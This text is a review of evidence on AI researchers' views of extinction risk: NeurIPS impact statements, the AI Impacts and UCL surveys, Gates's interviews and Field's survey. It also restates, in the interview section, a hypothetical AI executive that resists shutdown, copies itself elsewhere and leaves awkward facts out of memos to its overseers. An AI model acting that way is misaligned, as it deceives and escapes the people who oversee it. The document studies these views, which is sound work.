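The spread of the practice is better evidence. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) describes impact statements and ethics review moving from NeurIPS to other conferences and journals. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS ethics guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encouraged" authors to discuss consequences. Impact statements are now routine at ICML. A young researcher in 2026 has probably never submitted to NeurIPS without answering a question about harm, a requirement their supervisor would have found strange in 2015. Both may still answer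 it without much thought.

A fairer test would be whether authors discuss harm when they don't have to. NeurIPS withdrew the compulsory section in 2021, so researchers could have tested this by comparing papers from before and after the change. Ashurst and colleagues urged others to track these discussions, but warned that this would be harder once authors could put them anywhere in a paper.

*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) provides the longest record, though it covers the wider field. The researchers collected 101,919 papers posted on arXiv between 2014 and 2024 in four areas: AI, computer vision, language processing, and computers and society. Two assistants labelled about 1,000 sentences by hand, and the researchers then trained a program to recognise sentences that expressed an ethical value or a concern about society. They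 applied it to the papers' abstracts, introductions and conclusions, and inferred each author's discipline from their earlier publications.

Teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists or medical researchers, wrote the most about society. On average the program flagged 20.9 per cent of their sentences, compared with 7.8 per cent for teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers. But the computer science and engineering teams' share of all flagged sentences rose from 49 per cent in 2014 to 71 per cent in 2024, while the share from the teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 25.7 to 3.8 per cent. Computer science and engineering teams did not become a noticeably larger part of the field over that time, so the number of flagged sentences in their average paper must have risen by roughly 45 per cent relative to the average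 for the whole field.

Markus and colleagues suggest that impact statements may have contributed to this change. They suggest it may also have happened because AI research has moved from basic methods towards applications, and because some people who count as computer scientists now work on questions from social science. The conference rules seem unlikely to be the main cause, since the computer scientists' share was already rising well before 2020. If the rules had greatly increased interest in the subject, the overall proportion of writing about society would probably have risen too, but Markus and colleagues found no clear rise. Their measure also counts work on hate speech and healthcare as well as warnings about AI, so a paper on reading medical scans could score highly without mentioning any danger.

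The rules seem to have made a short answer about harm a normal part of publishing, and they gave a minority of authors a reason to think carefully. There is no good evidence that they changed which projects researchers chose, the more ambitious aim of the original proposal. But NeurIPS never tried that proposal in full. Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to demand well-supported arguments, whereas NeurIPS required only a statement, which could be two words long. The weak results therefore count against an ungraded requirement more than against the idea of using peer review to change norms. Grading would also have been difficult, because most reviewers were machine learning researchers too and may have felt no better qualified to assess harm than the authors.

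### How little concerned catastrophe

None of these studies gives the share of authors who wrote about human extinction or loss of control over AI, but it was probably very small. Nanayakkara and colleagues report no such category of impact. Their smallest category contained 17 statements, however, so a handful of authors could have raised the subject without appearing in the results.

Ashurst and colleagues listed the statements' 30 most common words relating to effects on society. "Safety" came last with 202 uses, about half as many as "privacy", which had 403. But "safety" can refer to a self-driving car's brakes or to a system that escapes control. The word "malicious" appeared 113 times, which suggests that many authors who imagined serious harm were thinking of people misusing AI. Ashurst and colleagues released the full set of statements, so anyone could search for "extinction" or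 "existential" to check whether the 2020 statements mentioned existential risk.

The official guidance gave authors little reason to raise existential risk. The checklist's examples of harm in 2024 and 2025 included disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions and breaches of privacy. The code of ethics in NeurIPS's 2026 handbook adds discrimination, environmental damage and several other concerns. Under its safety entry, researchers should consider whether their technology could injure or kill people through direct use, side effects or misuse. An author could fit an existential risk under "side effects", but the code contains no mention of extinction or loss of human control.

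The GPT-3 paper shows that even a serious discussion of harm could leave out existential risk. Its co-authors included Dario Amodei, who had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" four years earlier, and some contributors worked mainly on analysing the model's ethical implications. Ashurst and colleagues describe the paper's detailed discussions of misuse, fairness and energy use. Readers could connect these harms to that particular model, and researchers could study them at the time.

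Impact statements are also poorly suited to describing a danger that many papers create together. One paper in the sample of 300 argued that because it improved existing capabilities without introducing a radically new one, it was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology they didn't already have. Almost any incremental paper could say the same, often truthfully. If thousands of small improvements eventually produce a system that people cannot control, each author could have answered the conference's question honestly without mentioning that risk.

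## What surveys show about researchers' views of extinction risk

NeurIPS impact statements are poor evidence of what researchers believe about extinction, because a researcher could write an honest one without mentioning it. Surveys are better evidence, but the two largest seem to contradict each other. In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, and the median respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In June and July 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) asked a larger group what most worried them about AI, and only about 3 per cent named existential risk.

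Both results can be true, because someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and still worry more about something else. It is harder to tell how well either result represents the field.

### What the two teams asked

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people to take a survey. All had recently published at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the survey. The researchers asked every participant to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave human extinction as the example of an extremely bad effect.

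Participants also estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". For this question, they were not told to assume that such machines would exist. Each person received one of three versions of the question at random.

| What participants judged in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
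| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

A median of 5 per cent means that at least half of the participants gave that figure or a higher one, but their answers varied widely. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9 per cent because some participants gave much higher figures. Even so, 68 per cent of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

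The 10 per cent median is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many answers were rough impressions. The wording also affected other answers. Participants who named the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of surpassing people at every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates implied 34 years.

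The UCL team (O'Donovan and colleagues) instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from their list of arXiv authors, and 3,718 participants answered the question in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and jobs (7.1 per cent). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4 per cent.

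### How both results can be true

Many of the harms that UCL's respondents named were already happening. In 2024 a researcher could easily find fake videos on social media, but nobody had built a system capable of ending humanity. Someone who gave extinction a 5 per cent chance thought it unlikely, and could reasonably be more troubled by the videos.

Participants in AI Impacts' own survey had much the same priorities. Grace and colleagues showed eleven troubling scenarios to 1,345 people from the sample that produced the 5 per cent median, and asked how much concern each scenario deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86 per cent calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79 per cent. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals was seventh in the published ranking.

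The AI Impacts figures also limit how many participants can have thought catastrophe likely. Suppose that x per cent of them put extremely bad outcomes at 50 per cent or more. In all, 38 per cent gave at least 10 per cent, and another 20 per cent gave between 5 and 10 per cent. If everyone gave the lowest figure consistent with this, the mean would be

0.50x + 0.10(38 − x) + 0.05 × 20 = 0.40x + 4.8

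The mean estimate among AI Impacts' participants was 9 per cent, so no more than about 10.5 per cent of them can have thought extinction at least as likely as not, or 12 per cent if the published figures were rounded unfavourably. If people named extinction as their top worry only when they thought it at least that likely, at most about a tenth of these participants would have named it. In the UCL survey 3 per cent did, which is well within that limit.

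Researchers could believe that AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people without putting extinction first. That chance amounts to 400 million expected deaths, but few people worry in proportion to expected deaths, and UCL did not ask which problem was most important. Some AI Impacts participants may also have had outcomes other than extinction in mind. Katja Grace, who led the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction. She adds that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about other things.

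Some evidence also suggests that people who say 5 per cent may not mean it. In a separate study, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Some first saw the odds of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A shift of that size would turn 5 per cent into roughly 1 in 20 million.

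Grace replies that someone who meant a tiny fraction of 1 per cent and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that researchers have seen this effect only once. She adds that many participants gave 10 per cent or more, which would be a strange way to express a tiny probability. This is a good answer to the idea that people were rounding up, but a weaker one to the possibility that many had no settled estimate and would have given a different number if asked differently.

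### How the UCL team counted worries

O'Donovan and colleagues describe the 3 per cent figure as a corrective to the safety community's emphasis on long-term, speculative risks. They conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal" technology, whose dangers come from how people use it. However, the figure depends on how the team divided its categories.

Three other categories cover similar ground. "Alignment and control" accounts for 4.0 per cent of answers, "advanced AI" for 2.0 per cent and "disempowerment" for 1.0 per cent. Together with existential risk, they account for at most 10.4 per cent. The true figure may be lower because the team could assign up to three categories to one answer and may have counted some people more than once. The percentages for all the categories add up to about 137, so overlap was fairly common. If everyone in the three smaller categories was also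 in "alignment and control", the true figure would be only 4.0 per cent.

The maximum almost certainly overstates fear of extinction. One answer under "alignment and control" concerned high-stakes decisions made with AI that might not share human interests, which could mean decisions in a hospital or a court. The example for "advanced AI" was "I think the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which hardly sounds like a worry.

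The team did combine related categories in another case, reporting that nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Combining the four categories about advanced AI in the same way would have given a figure between 4.0 and 10.4 per cent, and the upper end would be comparable to the largest single category. Misuse would still have been a much more common worry, but the gap would have looked smaller than the one between 25 and 3 per cent.

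Karanam, who did most of the sorting, gave a more qualified account than the paper's abstract. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she wrote that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. She found that about the same proportion worried about existential risk in universities as in industry, which she took as a sign that the language of existential risk had spread beyond a niche in Silicon Valley. Most researchers, however, had more immediate concerns.

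Researchers' worries varied with their expectations about AGI. In the UCL survey, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, so respondents may have understood it differently. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 per cent worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. Hype worried 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. This pattern fits the existential risk argument, because someone who rejects its first step, that AGI will arrive, has little reason to worry about the rest.

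### Who replied

Most of the people the two teams contacted did not answer. If their opinions differed from those of the people who did, non-response bias would skew the results.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent for their UCL survey, which counts all 7,595 people who started it. Only 5,318 people finished it, or 5.3 per cent of those invited, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent. Grace compares a rate of 4 per cent for UCL with 15 per cent for her own AI Impacts survey, but the 15 per cent includes everyone who answered any question. The fairest comparison is between completed surveys, which gives about 14 per cent for AI Impacts and 5.3 per cent for UCL.

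Grace also complains that the UCL team's method of choosing its population was opaque. The 2026 paper answers much of that complaint by naming the four arXiv subject categories, giving the dates and describing a random draw. But the people who replied were not necessarily a random sample. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

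AI Impacts tried harder to reach people who weren't interested. It offered participants $50, sent many reminders and described the subject in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. Almost everyone who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Grace calculates that the median would still be 5 per cent in a worst case where the least concerned 5 per cent left early and the least concerned 5 per cent of those remaining skipped the second extinction question.

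People who never started the survey could also skew the results if their views differ from those of participants. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 58 per cent of participants gave a probability of at least 5 per cent, which is odds of 58 to 42. If people with this view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the odds among all researchers would be almost exactly even, and any stronger bias would put the median for the whole group below 5 per cent. Bringing the share of all researchers with this view down to a quarter would take a much larger bias, with concerned people replying at more than four times the rate of others. The finding that a large minority of researchers take the danger seriously is therefore more secure than the exact median.

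Grace's best evidence against a large bias comes from participants who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked participants how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Some chose "very little" (for example, they didn't remember having thought about it), and others chose "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times). These two groups also gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or similar disempowerment. They are unlikely to have answered the survey because of a strong concern about extinction, so committed safety researchers did not produce the headline result. Only about 10 per cent of participants called the subject a particular interest.

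The same result is also a reason to take the number less seriously. People who couldn't remember thinking about the question gave the same median answer as everyone else, so 5 per cent may just be what a cautious person writes when asked about an unfamiliar danger. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, which could mean that reflection increases concern or that people who are already concerned spend more time on the subject. Grace's question also relied on people's own reports of how much they had thought, whereas Field's later survey of 111 experts tested their familiarity with safety concepts.

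The known differences between groups do not suggest that the survey exaggerated concern much. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to reply, and their median estimates of extinction risk were higher.

The UCL survey's low response rate matters less for its main finding. If people who worried most about existential risk had been half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 6.6 per cent instead of 3.4, which is still a small minority.

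### Objections to asking for a probability

After Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) posted the AI Impacts survey results in January, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers whom AI Impacts had invited to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined after reading the questions. He thought that many of them reflected a "doomer" perspective, and he objected in particular to the assumption that machines would surpass people at every task. He argued that almost any answer based on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion.

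Dietterich's objection applies to the question about long-run effects, but the three extinction questions did not include the assumption, so a participant who thought such machines impossible could have answered 0 per cent. The medians for those questions were still 5 or 10 per cent, so the assumption can't explain the result. He made a stronger point when he said that most participants had not carried out a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts did not ask them to justify their figures. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates that justify closer study.

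Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it did not specify how AI would cause extinction, and that vague speculation about extinction distracts people from urgent problems. A more precise scenario would have made the answers easier to interpret. It would also have produced lower estimates if people reasoned consistently, since any one route to extinction is less likely than all of them combined. But the median was higher for the question about loss of control, which suggests that respondents might not have reasoned consistently.

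Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey's choice of venues left out the main AI ethics conferences. This omission limits which researchers the survey can represent. She also suspected that junior people would be more likely to reply because they get fewer emails. A skew toward junior researchers seems to matter little here, because Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

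Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funders, some of whom support work on existential risk. Grace answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of it goes to paying participants to reduce bias. AI Impacts has released its questions and anonymised data, so readers can judge the survey without having to trust her motives.

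O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for such probabilities. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves them no room to describe the risks in other ways. Much of this is fair, since knowing how to train a neural network doesn't help anyone predict how governments will respond to a crisis. But the published results do show uncertainty. For example, 64 per cent of participants gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

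Grace's defence is that people had often assumed that nobody who worked on AI was worried about extinction. That would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true, but she thinks the survey's answers disprove it. More than a hundred researchers also named existential risk as their main worry in response to UCL's open question. That question could not show how many others considered extinction a serious but secondary danger, since they would have written about something else. But a survey that asks only about extinction could easily leave the impression that researchers think of little else, so the two methods are more useful together than either is alone.

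### What changed between 2016 and 2023

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the organization has repeated its survey with nearly the same questions. The results can therefore show how the field's average opinion has changed, but not whether individual researchers changed their minds.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
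| Median chance of extremely good outcomes | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Machines have a 50% chance of surpassing people at every task by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The largest change in attitudes to safety research came before ChatGPT, which was released nearly four months after the 2022 survey closed in early August. Only 167 people answered the question about safety research in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the 19-point rise is about twice the margin of error for samples of that size. The 2-point rise over the next year could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT's success and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk therefore seem to have had little immediate effect on this opinion, perhaps because most researchers already held it.

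It was also easy for participants to support more safety research, because AI Impacts defined it broadly, as research aimed mainly at reducing any risk from AI, and asked what society should do without asking what participants would give up to do it. Grace and colleagues summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced system would give people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted. In 2023, 54 per cent called the problem it describes very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But participants did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than those other problems, which was less encouraging for advocates of safety research.

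Many participants also doubted other people's fears. In 2016, most said that misunderstandings of AI research played a large part in people's concerns about future AI. In 2023, 55 per cent still said that such concerns were due to misunderstandings to a large extent or almost entirely. A researcher could hold this view and still give extinction a 5 per cent chance, perhaps because they think the public worries about the wrong things.

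Between 2022 and 2023, survey participants came to expect powerful AI sooner but rated catastrophe less likely. Their forecast for when machines would surpass people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The mean probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share who put it at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent.

The change in the sample probably doesn't explain this fall. AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023, but those who had published at the original two answered much like the rest. Different completion rates might explain some of it. In 2022, 73 per cent of participants finished the survey, compared with 95 per cent in 2023. Grace's argument that dropouts could hardly have changed the result is therefore much weaker for 2022.

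The median of 5 per cent was also less stable than the three AI Impacts surveys suggest. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 took part, a response rate of about 20 per cent, which was higher than in either of AI Impacts' later surveys. Grace and colleagues report that the median chance these respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. The lower figure may reflect chance, differences in the questionnaire or a temporary change in opinion.

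### Other groups of experts

In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers by Michael and colleagues, 36 per cent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents could have taken "plausibly" to mean anything from a 1 per cent chance to a 50 per cent chance, so this result is hard to compare with a median probability. The survey also reached only 327 of the 6,323 researchers in its target group.

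In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked several groups to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 per cent among AI experts but 0.38 per cent among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The gap is a reason not to assume that knowledge of AI is the only expertise that matters, although being good at forecasting elections doesn't guarantee good judgement about unprecedented technology.

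O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76 per cent of 475 AAAI members surveyed thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This is compatible with half of UCL's respondents calling AGI inevitable, since someone can expect it to arrive by a different method. Asked to choose between priorities, 77 per cent of the AAAI members preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent preferred pursuing AGI directly. The choice was rather easy, because few people would openly favour an unacceptable balance. The survey is relevant to an earlier step in the argument, but neither result gives a probability of extinction.

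Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard looked for patterns in how 2,352 AI scientists judged AI's risks and benefits. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 41 per cent of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Another 21 per cent were positive about AI, and fewer than 10 per cent were sceptical. Participants in AI Impacts' survey had a similar mixture of hope and fear. When a researcher expects AI to cure diseases but also sees some chance of disaster, reporting only one of those opinions can easily misrepresent their view.

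Members of the safety community gave much higher estimates. In a February 2026 poll on existential risk, the median among 59 AI safety leaders was 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3. The median participant in the AI Impacts survey gave 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. Moving from 5 to 25 per cent would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6.3.

The leaders have probably considered the arguments more carefully than most machine learning researchers, but they chose their careers partly because they found those arguments convincing. One would therefore expect their median to be high whether or not the arguments are sound. One critic also objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas and had given them memos to read before polling them.

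### Opinion since 2024

Both large surveys are now old for the field. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in June 2026 its website still listed the results as "coming soon", and no release is known since then.

Researchers may have become more cautious about the pace of AI development. In 2023 AI Impacts asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower progress was the choice of 35 per cent, and faster progress of 39 per cent. Most who preferred slower progress wanted a modest slowdown, and only 5 per cent of all participants chose "much slower". In the UCL survey a year later, about 40 per cent opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 per cent were in favour, according to Tech Brew (2025).

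On 7 November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The original publication, sample size, recruitment method and question wording could not be found. Opposing development at the greatest possible speed is a much weaker position than wanting to stop it, and a question that combines slowing with stopping could attract people who want only a modest delay. The result would be strong evidence of a change since 2023 if it came from a broad sample of conference authors, but much weaker evidence if the organisers had recruited people already concerned about safety.

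## What happens when researchers hear the arguments

A researcher who gives a low estimate of extinction risk may have weighed the argument and found a flaw in it, or may never have heard it. The large surveys recorded opinions without first presenting the argument, so their results can't easily distinguish these two groups. In 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, put the argument to 97 AI researchers one at a time and noted where each objected.

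### Gates's interviews

According to *Interviews*, the project's public archive, Gates chose 92 of the 97 at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five on recommendation. The recruiting email offered payment for a conversation about AI and the future of the field. Gates left safety out of it to avoid attracting people who already cared about the subject. Usually fewer than one in twenty replied, and Gates thought the low response rate favoured friendly, sociable people with time to spare. The interviewees were about 31 on average, and 38 were doctoral students.

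The conversations described in *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)* (Gates, 2022) lasted 40 to 60 minutes and began with the benefits and risks of AI and what the world might look like in fifty years. Gates then mentioned the progress since 2012 and asked whether more money, data and computing power would eventually produce a system general enough to do any job, including a chief executive's.

Next, Gates asked the researcher to imagine instructing that AI executive to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to express such instructions mathematically, so the system might pursue a slightly different goal. The last step illustrates instrumental convergence. The executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, and if people must approve its plans from a one-page memo, it can leave out the awkward facts.

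| Claim | Answered | Accepted it at some point | Common reasons for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI this general will eventually exist | 96 | 73 | Current progress doesn't point that way |
| It will fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and this is dangerous | 95 | 55 | Normal development will solve the problem; testing will catch it; humans have the same problem |
| It will have an incentive to avoid being shut down, and this is dangerous | 91 | 55 | Designers won't give it such an objective; people or other AI systems will oversee it |

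These acceptance counts are on the high side because they include anyone who called a claim valid at any point in the conversation. Of the 55 people who accepted the second claim, 18 also rejected it at some point, and 15 of the 55 did the same with the third. Among academics who answered both questions, 44 per cent accepted both claims.

Many of the interviewees' doubts about general AI concerned the systems of the time. The interviews took place about nine months before the release of ChatGPT, and that objection is now much weaker. Some interviewees also thought that human creativity or biology was special, or that a machine would need a body.

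The objections to the second claim have held up better. Gates was puzzled by the idea that normal development would solve alignment, since companies have other goals. But companies adopted RLHF for commercial reasons, which gives the idea some support. When interviewees pointed out that humans are also misaligned with one another, Gates replied that most humans have little power and that they resemble each other far more than an AI system would have to resemble them.

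On the third claim, some researchers said that people could physically stop the machine, or simply not tell it that it could be shut down. Gates answered that a system able to reason as well as a person might copy itself elsewhere, and would work out that machines have off switches. Gates conceded that no system in 2022 behaved this way, and sympathised with those who thought it too early to predict how future systems would fail, since someone worried about AI in the 1950s, knowing nothing of deep learning, could hardly have made much progress. Another 17 interviewees thought misuse was a bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, which may have influenced some answers.

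Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both claims, as were those with more highly cited work. Reinforcement learning specialists were more receptive to the alignment claim than computer vision specialists. Gates (2022) warns against trusting the comparisons between subfields in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*. Gates and a colleague also examined many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some would look strong by chance.

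### Changed beliefs and unchanged work

Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 participants, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51 per cent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had led them to do something new in their work. Both figures are high for a conversation of under an hour, though something as small as reading a paper could count as a new action.

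The follow-up had no question about which way people's beliefs had moved. Among those who had accepted the alignment claim, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, a lower share than among those who had rejected it. For some of the doubters, the effect may have been that they found better objections.

Twelve people later reported doing something new, but none of them were among the 13 who had expressed some interest in alignment research during the interview. All 12 had either said they weren't interested or not answered that question, which Gates found strange. Accepting the alignment claim also made almost no difference to whether people wanted to work on the problem. Among the 50 who answered both questions, 68 per cent of those who accepted the claim said no, compared with 69 per cent of those who rejected it.

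Gates concluded that researchers took the question to mean whether they had room for a project close to their existing work. Interested researchers usually wanted to learn more or wanted a specific problem to start on. Others felt that the subject was someone else's job, or said they would first need to see examples in existing systems.

In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn reports much the same from less formal conversations. As a student in Tübingen, he talked to 100 to 200 academics, mostly doctoral students, and found them more open than he had expected. But even those who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they did. Many preferred to redescribe their existing topic to sound more like safety. That was a sensible choice for someone who needed an academic job, because they knew that if they worked on safety they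 might struggle to publish or be taken less seriously.

The few professors Hobbhahn met were quicker to dismiss the problem. He offered several possible reasons, including that their standing depended on their current field, that he was much junior to them, and that they had worked with AI for years and repeatedly seen it fall short of what people promised. An outsider could not tell whether a professor who dismissed the problem was reluctant to change fields or was judging from experience.

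### Which texts researchers liked

Gates also worked with Collin Burns on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a small test of introductory material. About 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rated eight articles and talks from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

Participants most liked "More Is Different for AI", a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Gates's talk about the interviews came second, followed by an article in which Sam Bowman urged his fellow language-processing researchers to engage with safety. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard came second to last and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, although both were popular within the safety community. In their comments, participants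 said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence, and that they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear.

The test can't separate style from content, so researchers' apparent preference for technical writing by their peers may have another explanation. When Gates and Burns published the results, a reader pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction. Participants may have liked the posts because there was less in them to disagree with. Gates's talk is a partial counterexample, since it discussed alignment and extinction at length and still did well. But it also described what the audience's own colleagues thought, and participants knew that Gates was running the study.

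Participants could also see the authors' names, so they may have been responding to reputation. They all went through the material in the same order, starting with Stuart Russell and Bowman, which could have affected how they received the rest.

With so few readers, small differences in the ranking mean little. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for how much people liked his posts and Gates averaged 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. The difference divided by its own standard error is

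(5.7 − 5.4) / √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.06

A gap at least this large would arise by chance nearly three times in ten. That figure is approximate because the calculation treats the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people. More importantly, Gates and Burns did not ask whether any of the material had changed anyone's mind.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tried to measure how well doubters knew the argument. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and 9 per cent were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections raised in 42 of Gates's interviews.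 Seven of the statements bear on the existential risk argument.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
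| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

People who expected AI to remain a tool without goals were more likely to think that others exaggerated the risks and that an off switch would always work. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". People with the opposing outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own and to believe that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Those closer to the tool outlook generally wanted AGI sooner.

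These clusters describe correlations between answers and don't divide the participants neatly into two camps. Since 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned and 43 per cent thought people overstated the risks, at least 20 per cent agreed with both. Someone can reasonably think a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to watch for it. The 77 per cent figure (78 per cent in Field's abstract) is therefore weak evidence that researchers fear extinction.

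Field's abstract understates the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence, giving it as 21 per cent. In the detailed results, 21 per cent is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 16 per cent or so knew a little about it, and 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard the name. Most participants were still unfamiliar with the idea under that name.

Participants then read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings: an article by Russell, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which predicts very rapid progress. The fourth, used as a comparison, was a *WIRED* news story on preventing misuse that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. Afterwards they rated the statements again and were slightly more concerned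 on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

Field takes the lack of change as a sign that people hold these outlooks firmly. That is possible, but only 87 participants reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a text would probably have had to shift its readers by more than half a point on the five-point scale to be reliably distinguishable from the others. A few minutes of reading might easily have a smaller effect that still mattered across a whole discipline.

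### Whether unfamiliarity explains the doubt

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstated the risks, but the correlation was −0.23, which when squared means that familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. A comparison of percentages looks more dramatic. Of the participants familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that people can't easily check, 15 per cent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

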